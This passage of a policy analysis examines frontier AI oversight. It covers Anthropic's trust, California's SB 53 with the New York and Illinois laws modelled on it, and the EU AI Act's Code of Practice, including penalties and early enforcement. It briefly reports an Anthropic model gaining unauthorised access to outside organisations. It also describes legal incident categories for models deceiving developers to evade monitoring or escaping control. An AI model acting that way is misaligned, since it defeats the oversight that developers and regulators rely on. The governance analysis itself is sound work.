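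The current policy gives the trustees more specific powers over risk reports. They approve any report that relies heavily on the dangers of rivals' models, can request outside reviews, and approve the reviewers. They can also declare, on their own judgment, that the public version of a report leaves out too much for readers to assess its conclusions, which is one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review.

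For most reports, however, Anthropic's management decides first and informs the trust afterwards. Anthropic is not known to have published a report that required the trust's approval. The trust's powers over these reports are also less secure than its right to elect directors, because they come from a policy that the board can change after consulting the trustees.

### Whether the trust constrains Anthropic

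Critics first question how much the trustees know. The trustees rely on briefings from the company they are supposed to oversee, and all four are known for work outside AI safety. Mowshowitz described the trust as looking like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The policy requires Anthropic to update the board quarterly on staff reports of possible breaches, but does not require it to update the trust.

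Outside reviewers could help with this problem. METR's reviews have given the trustees an independent account of Anthropic's risks, and the trustees can request more. Mowshowitz complains that they had not done so by August. This is a stronger complaint than saying they lack information, because they had a way to get it.

It is also unclear who could act if the trustees neglected their purpose. The trust agreement allows enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. No attorney general is known to have an agreement with Anthropic like those California and Delaware made with OpenAI.

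The main defence is that the trust's power to elect directors shapes decisions before anyone needs a veto. Executives who know that the trust can replace a majority of the board have a reason to avoid proposals its appointees would reject. Those appointees also hold important positions. Hastings is the lead independent director, and in October Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee. On this view, the lack of any public veto could be a sign that the arrangement works.

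The trustees' silence could equally mean that they rarely disagree with management. Their appointments are better evidence, and so far they have chosen experienced executives and officials who could probably oversee a very large company well. It is less clear whether those directors would stop a profitable model. The trustees also left a seat empty while the chief executive could break ties, which suggests that they were not preparing for a confrontation.

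In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, published on the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) recalled the failed attempt by OpenAI's directors to dismiss Sam Altman three years earlier and asked who at Anthropic could say no. The trust has a clear legal right to elect directors who would say no. But if Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic's founders and staff could overrule the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision.

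## California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to every large developer, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust each constrain one company, and only if a few directors or trustees choose to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires each company to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not set a level of safety that models must reach.

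Legislators built the law on the voluntary pledges. In the act's findings, they noted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Keeping the law close to existing practice probably helped it pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had failed while those that matched industry practice had become law.

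### Which developers the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

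| | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Not required | Must publish one and follow it |
| Transparency report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report to the state | Must report to the state |
| Risks from internal use | Not required | Regular summaries to the state |
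| Misleading statements | Banned about catastrophic risk | Also banned about following the framework |
| Maximum fine under SB 53 | None | $1 million per violation |

The revenue test exempts small companies from the paperwork, but it does not measure how dangerous a company's models are. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing would not need a framework. It would have to report a serious incident, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

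The computing threshold makes the law predictable, because a developer can calculate a model's training operations before training starts, but it has a different weakness. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a very capable model can fall below the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argued that the definition has to keep up with the technology. SB 53 partly provides for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, although only the legislature can change them.

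### How a company's own words become binding

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. Describing an approach is a light duty, since a company could satisfy the clause on outside assessment by explaining that it hires assessors when it thinks they would be useful.

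The duty to comply is much stronger. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model before release for its ability to help make biological weapons.

| What the company does | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Skips the test and keeps quiet | Violation, because it has not followed its framework |
| Skips the test and claims to have run it | Violation, plus another for the false statement |
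| Calls the release an update, not a new model | Depends on how a court reads "new model" |
| Deletes the promise and publishes the new text, with a reason, within 30 days | Lawful |
| Never made the promise | Lawful |

The first two rows show the law's main achievement. Before 2026, a company that quietly skipped a promised test risked embarrassment if anyone found out, and now it also risks a lawsuit. A court can now also reject the company's interpretation of its own framework. That would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, although no court is known to have ruled on such a dispute.

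The last two rows show the law's main weakness. SB 53 does not require any particular test or safeguard, and a company can lawfully drop one if it publishes the change. The company has 30 days after making a change to publish it, so it could arguably amend its framework, release a model under the new terms and publish the amendment afterwards. A court might hold that the company has to follow the published version until it publishes a new one, but the law's text does not settle the point.

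The mechanism also encourages vague promises. A company's lawyers have a reason to prefer a promise to test models "as appropriate" over a promise to test every model before release, because the company will almost never violate the vaguer one. In the two-developer example, SB 53 raises F, the expected penalty, for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one.

Supporters accept this in exchange for flexibility. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument has some merit. If a company weakens its framework, anyone can compare the two versions and read its reasons, which are also covered by the ban on misleading statements. A framework must also describe how the company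 incorporates national and international standards, so a weak one will become easier to spot as those standards develop. These requirements put the most pressure on companies that care what legislators, customers and staff think of them.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic divides its promises between its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its legal duties, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was in the voluntary policy. If it had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have removed it, but would have had to publish a justification, and could have been fined for breaking the promise before then. OpenAI's framework for regulators also omits its promise to halt development.

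A reasonable argument for keeping legal duties and voluntary aims separate is that a company fined for every missed goal would set fewer goals. If the security research deadline that Anthropic postponed in May 2026 had been a legal duty, the company might never have published it. But if the two are separate, the enforceable document will tend to contain only what the company is sure it can do, and readers may not know which of the company's promises are legally binding.

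The division may be open to challenge, however. SB 53 defines a framework by what it does, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description. The attorney general could claim that Anthropic has to follow both documents. Anthropic could answer that the statute requires only one framework, which the company has published.

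Voluntary documents have some legal weight. The ban on misleading statements covers a developer's statements about catastrophic risk, or about how it manages that risk, wherever they appear. A false claim in one of Anthropic's risk reports could therefore be unlawful even if no law required the report. The ban exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

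### What the state finds out

Frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. The State of California counts four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
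- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

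The first three kinds of incident require harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 unless somebody got hurt. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody and also fell outside the reporting duty. Only reports of the fourth kind can warn the state before harm occurs, and the developer makes the first judgment about whether the deception raised the risk enough to require a report.

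A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymized summary every year. Because there are so few large developers, the office may have to leave out many details to keep readers from guessing which company each incident involved.

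Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they report to the office. This requirement covers the period before a release, when outsiders usually know least about a model. The summaries are confidential. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the final bill, late amendments removed a duty to disclose these assessments to the public. SB 53 gives the office no explicit power to demand the full assessment or inspect the company.

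### Employees as a check

The state cannot inspect frontier developers, so it depends heavily on their employees to report problems. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing a "covered employee", or using a contract to silence one, for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

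An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee every month on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any director a report accuses. These quarterly reports could help a board like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, whose members otherwise hear about most dangers from the executives they oversee.

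But the whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the California Legislature removed contractors before passing the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. "Illusion" goes too far, because other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team who reveals a broken promise therefore has some protection.

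An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no rule is in a weaker position. So is a covered employee who takes a concern to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR, since neither is on SB 53's list of recipients. Staff also have fewer violations to report when their company's framework promises less.

### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

The attorney general alone can seek a civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million for each one. An earlier version of the bill had set the limit at $10 million. For a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the smallest that counts as large, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's sales. For the leading companies it is far less. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's account of its prospectus, was $16.8 billion:

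- $16.8 billion ÷ 92 days = about $183 million a day
- $183 million ÷ 24 hours = about $7.6 million an hour
- $1 million ÷ $7.6 million = 0.13 hours, or about eight minutes.

A late amendment cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, but the change mattered less than its size suggests, because even the old limit equalled only about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, though SB 53 does not explain how to count them. If a company skipped the same test for five models, a court might find one violation or five. Even 100 violations at the maximum would cost Anthropic less than a day's revenue.

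The fine alone therefore cannot offset a strong commercial reason to break a promise. If skipping a month of tests would earn a company $100 million, even a guaranteed fine of $1 million would take back only 1% of the gain. The law's other effects probably matter more. A company that breaks its framework is breaking the law, and its lawyers and directors will treat that more seriously than a missed goal. A lawsuit would also give the state access to internal documents, and a finding against the company could help other people sue it.

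### Enforcement in the first year

No court is known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the California Department of Justice opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in August and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the department's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The attorney general can therefore demand information even though the Office of Emergency Services has no such power under SB 53, but in this case the investigation began after a public incident.

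In mid-November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

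Nuisance law is much older than SB 53 and does not depend on what a company wrote in its framework. The state can use it to argue that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, whereas SB 53 mainly lets the state argue that a company broke its own rules or misdescribed them. Nuisance law is also less predictable, because no legislature has set out what it requires of an AI developer. OpenAI may find it harder to rebut a general claim that it endangered the public than a claim that it skipped a particular test.

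### New York and Illinois

Two other states have adopted most of California's approach.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Similar, without California's whistleblower rules | Similar to California's, plus audits |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
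| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Only the attorney general can enforce the law |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York closely into line with California, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some differences remain, including New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its exemption for accredited universities engaged in academic research, as KPMG (2026) noted in its comparison of the three laws.

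The RAISE Act also applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such limit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggested that New York's limit might make its law easier to defend in court, because the US Constitution restricts how far a state can regulate business in other states.

Illinois made the largest change. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* described it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The act's whistleblower rules and some disclosure duties start in January 2027, a year before its framework and audit duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

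The auditors will check whether developers follow their own frameworks, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily. The law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. If audits raised the chance of catching a breach from one in ten to nine in ten, the expected cost of a $1 million fine would rise from $100,000 to $900,000. That is still small for a frontier developer, so an audit will have more effect if people outside the company learn the result. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the Illinois act includes rules on publishing audit results, which the White House accord of September 2026 lacks.

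A developer that sells nationwide has little reason to write a different framework for each state, so Illinois's audits could benefit people elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reported signs that the industry was already conforming to the three states' common standard without a federal one. None of the three laws lets members of the public sue for a breach of the safety duties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar such suits, while California lets only its attorney general seek the penalty but has no equally explicit ban. California does let covered employees sue over retaliation.

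### Who verifies the companies in California

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest assessment of SB 53 so far, and it is sympathetic. It starts from the dilemma that regulating too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The law relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and on public bodies to verify the companies' claims.

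Singer and colleagues think California's early decisions will matter for years, including how much detail it expects in a framework and how it sorts incident reports. They also want the state to increase the supply of competent evaluators, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They expect further policy to follow SB 53 and think it should.

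The account of SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence is persuasive, but the word "verify" fits what California could do more closely than what the act provides for. The act creates no inspectors and requires no audits. Public bodies receive summaries written by the companies, incident reports that are seldom required, and whatever employees choose to disclose. The attorney general can investigate further, but usually needs some reason to suspect a breach first.

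Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-writer, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services. The law affects all three organisations. These moves show that companies, regulators and independent critics all recruit from the same small group of experts, but they do not discredit the analysis.

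In 2025, a California State Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require a yearly outside audit of each developer's compliance with its own framework, starting in 2030 so that the auditing industry had time to grow. The final act did not include this requirement.

In 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors but did not amend SB 53 or require audits. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, which developers can choose to hire. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that an audit under this law would be relevant but not conclusive in a later lawsuit over harm from the developer's AI. That gives developers some reason to volunteer for one. From 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards.

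In *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on both laws. He also asked them whether California should place independent verifiers inside developers' laboratories, have outsiders verify developers' frameworks, require a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more losses of control.

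According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agencies went beyond the questions they were asked. In November they recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under their proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers, was one of the four outside experts advising on the recommendations.

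State-set standards would close the largest gap in SB 53, because a company could no longer meet its legal duties by following a weak framework of its own. Mistakes by the state would also do more harm, since a badly chosen test would apply to every developer. The state would need staff who understand frontier models well enough to set the standards, and it would be competing with the companies it regulates to hire them.

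These are only recommendations, and most would need legislation. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign any such bill. California bills usually take effect the following January, as Moses notes, and an urgency bill, which can take effect sooner, needs a two-thirds vote. Without that vote, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, the same month as the Illinois audits.

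## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

Under SB 53, California mostly holds companies to promises they wrote themselves. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in every member state, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they have promised to. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

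### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and it counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the amended law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations meets this standard. The threshold is a tenth of California's and has no revenue test.

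A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets this condition, or after it learns that the model will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold.

The developer of such a model has four extra duties, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces. It must:

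- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- give the model and the hardware it runs on adequate protection against hackers.

Developers that let anyone download their models have the same four duties if the models carry systemic risk.

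### Dates and fines

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate developers, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Models that were on the market before the duties began, such as Claude Opus 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores an order. The developer can respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

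Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales, whereas SB 53's maximum fine is eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Suppose a company with $20 billion in turnover could gain $100 million by skipping a month of tests. The maximum fine would be $600 million. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected penalty would be $60 million and skipping the tests would still be profitable, but with a one-in-two chance, the expected penalty would rise to $300 million and exceed the gain. The fine is large enough to deter a breach like this, provided the AI Office can detect it.

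The Commission can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost it all its European sales of that model.

### How the Code of Practice works

The Act does not define state-of-the-art testing or adequate security. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

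Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory. A developer can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (interface, 2025) argues that this connection to law distinguishes the Code from pledges such as the Seoul commitments. The Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking the Code, but a signatory that ignored it would lose its simplest evidence of compliance. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

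### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

Each signatory writes a safety framework under the safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached.

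The company also sets acceptance criteria, which determine how much risk it will tolerate and with which safeguards. It has to leave a safety margin in case its tests understate what the model can do or someone gets around the safeguards.

Signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary withhold or recall it. This amounts to a commitment to pause. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, so it was still committed to something similar when it removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The Code's version is looser because each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the company must justify those criteria, and its decision to proceed, to a regulator that can now fine it.

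The chapter contains no competitor clause. A company can skip some steps for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but only if it knows enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. A company will know this about its own earlier models but seldom about a rival's. The security commitment separately exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

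The text does not expressly stop a company from including rivals' conduct in its acceptance criteria. But the company would have to persuade the AI Office that the risk from its own model was acceptable, and pointing to a rival's carelessness would be a poor argument for that.

### Reports, outside evaluators and incidents

By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory must give the AI Office a report on it, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The report explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable, what would change that conclusion and how it decided to proceed. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more. A signatory acting in good faith may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one.

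Signatories generally have to update the report on their most capable models every six months. They must also reassess a model before releasing a change that materially undermines the case for its safety. The Code lists increased computing power at the time of use as a possible example. Google's defence of Deep Think, that it ran on an older model, would therefore not be enough under the Code if extra computing power had made the model materially more capable.

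Both the company's own staff and independent evaluators, who cannot depend on the company financially or operationally, must test the model for each systemic risk. After release, a signatory must also give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework guarantee much less. However, a company can proceed without an outside evaluator if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if its model is similar enough to a safe one.

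The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The AI Office should therefore hear about stolen weights even if nobody gets hurt, unlike the authorities in California.

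A signatory can rewrite its framework at any time, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. It must also review the framework at least once a year and list any times it failed to follow the framework. The framework has to remain "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond the practices that developers generally accept. In principle, this prevents developers from lowering the standard by all relaxing their frameworks at once, but the AI Office would have to decide that a framework had fallen behind and be willing to defend that judgment.

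The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Who signed, and what refusal means

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories and one partial one.

| Position | Developers | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others | Through the Code |
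| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI | Through the Code on safety, by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Did not sign | Meta, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba | By other means on everything |

A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. If Meta sells or gives away a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has the same four duties and faces the same maximum fine as OpenAI. It has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which may take more work than following the Code, but it avoids the Code's more specific promises. For example, it must report a serious incident "without undue delay", but has not promised to do so within five days.

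Companies that signed the Code and companies that refused must therefore meet the same baseline. The Code mainly affects how they prove that they have met it.

### How the rules changed under pressure

The Act required a code of practice by 2 May 2025. The final version was published ten weeks late, 23 days before developers' duties began.

The final text loosened some requirements and tightened others. The law firm Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI* found that the final version had less detail on what a safety framework should contain and relied more on general principles. That gives companies more discretion over the document that matters most for frontier risks. The copyright chapter became stricter because the drafters replaced promises to use "best efforts" with unqualified ones (Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).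 The safety rules still applied only to models with systemic risk, as in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and several colleagues complained that the Code narrowed the scope of the Act. They also objected that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted on significant changes, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The European branch of CCIA, the technology trade group, complained that the Code went beyond the Act and was too prescriptive. The members' complaint about procedure is stronger than their complaint about scope, because the companies could respond to wording that legislators had not seen.

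The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI, meaning AI used in sensitive settings such as hiring. Legislators separated it from a larger package and passed it quickly so that it would take effect before the old deadline of 2 August (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

| Rules | Original date | Final date |
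|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines and other enforcement for those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

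The EU did not postpone the duties on frontier models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the same law expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers. Frontier developers probably got no delay partly because their duties had already applied for almost a year and most of them had signed the Code, so they could hardly argue that they needed more time to prepare.

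### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers during the year before it could issue fines. The European Commission describes these dialogues as its first tool of choice and expects to use formal powers when they are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the office's choices in its first months would shape whether developers took the Code seriously or treated it as "a voluntary gesture".

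The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and much higher pay for technical staff. They expected the frontier rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years unless the Commission revised it. The office can now draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

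The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

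In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face intrusion and to an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. The requests differ from a voluntary pledge because a company can now be fined solely for ignoring one or sending misleading answers.

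Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, which could help a company whose unreleased model caused harm during a test. But the duty to reduce systemic risks extends to risks from a model's development, and signatories to the Code promised to manage risks throughout a model's life.

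As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have fined a frontier developer or restricted a model. Four months is too short to conclude that it won't, since it has to gather evidence and hear the company's response before doing either.

### Whether companies changed their practice

OpenAI's safety documents offer some evidence that the EU's rules influenced the company. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but its later Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation, so the EU's rules are the more likely reason the topic returned.

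The new framework also shows that the change may be limited. As published, it had no tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires them for all four named risks. The AI Office may have a fuller version. If not, the office could ask OpenAI to add the missing tiers.

The evidence from Anthropic is harder to interpret. GovAI thought the information in the company's risk reports broadly matched what the Code requires developers to send the AI Office. Anthropic had its own reasons for introducing the reports, but a company that already had to collect this information for a regulator would also need less extra work to publish some of it.

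In July 2026, when the EU duties had applied for almost a year, the Future of Life Institute reported that four companies had weakened their pause commitments. This suggests that the duties alone did little to stop companies from weakening their voluntary policies. It does not show that enforcement fails, because the Commission could not yet enforce the duties. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) had predicted that the Code would probably push developers towards safer practices. Outsiders cannot yet test that prediction well, because the best evidence is in confidential reports to the AI Office.

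### Competitiveness and common rules

CCIA's European branch argued that the Code puts a heavier regulatory burden on companies that sign it. Developers do have to arrange outside evaluations and keep detailed records for ten years, and the Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks. When rivals release models a few weeks apart, a company that spends a month on testing can lose customers. A developer might release its models later in Europe or not at all, which would leave European businesses with weaker tools than their competitors. The European Commission accepted part of this argument when it proposed the delay for high-risk AI, saying it wanted the Act's implementation to be simple and "innovation-friendly".

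The reply, as in the two-developer example, is that much of a safeguard's cost to a company comes from adopting it when competitors don't, and a common rule removes that part. The Code also reduces the burden on small firms by letting them write shorter reports.

Anthropic cited its rivals when it dropped its promise to pause. GovAI's reply, that a company that sees the problem as collective should push harder for regulation, is particularly awkward for Anthropic. In Europe, Anthropic and its main American rivals, including Meta, already share a legal baseline.

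But the Code's shared security baseline is lower than what Anthropic says the industry needs. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most dangerous models have security that can resist attacks by states. The Code requires protection against insiders and against outside attackers with roughly the capability of ten professionals working for several months on a budget of up to €1 million. Companies must also consider "other expected threat actors". The Code does not name foreign governments, but the AI Office could argue that this phrase includes them.

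The rules are also weakest when developers compete using models they don't sell. A signatory must send a report when it puts a model on the market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research in California may never need one. Such a model could still speed up the company's work and put pressure on rivals to hurry. The reports go to the AI Office and not to other developers, so a careful company has to trust an office with a few dozen evaluators to notice if its rivals neglect safety.

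## Attempts to weaken, block or strengthen AI safety law

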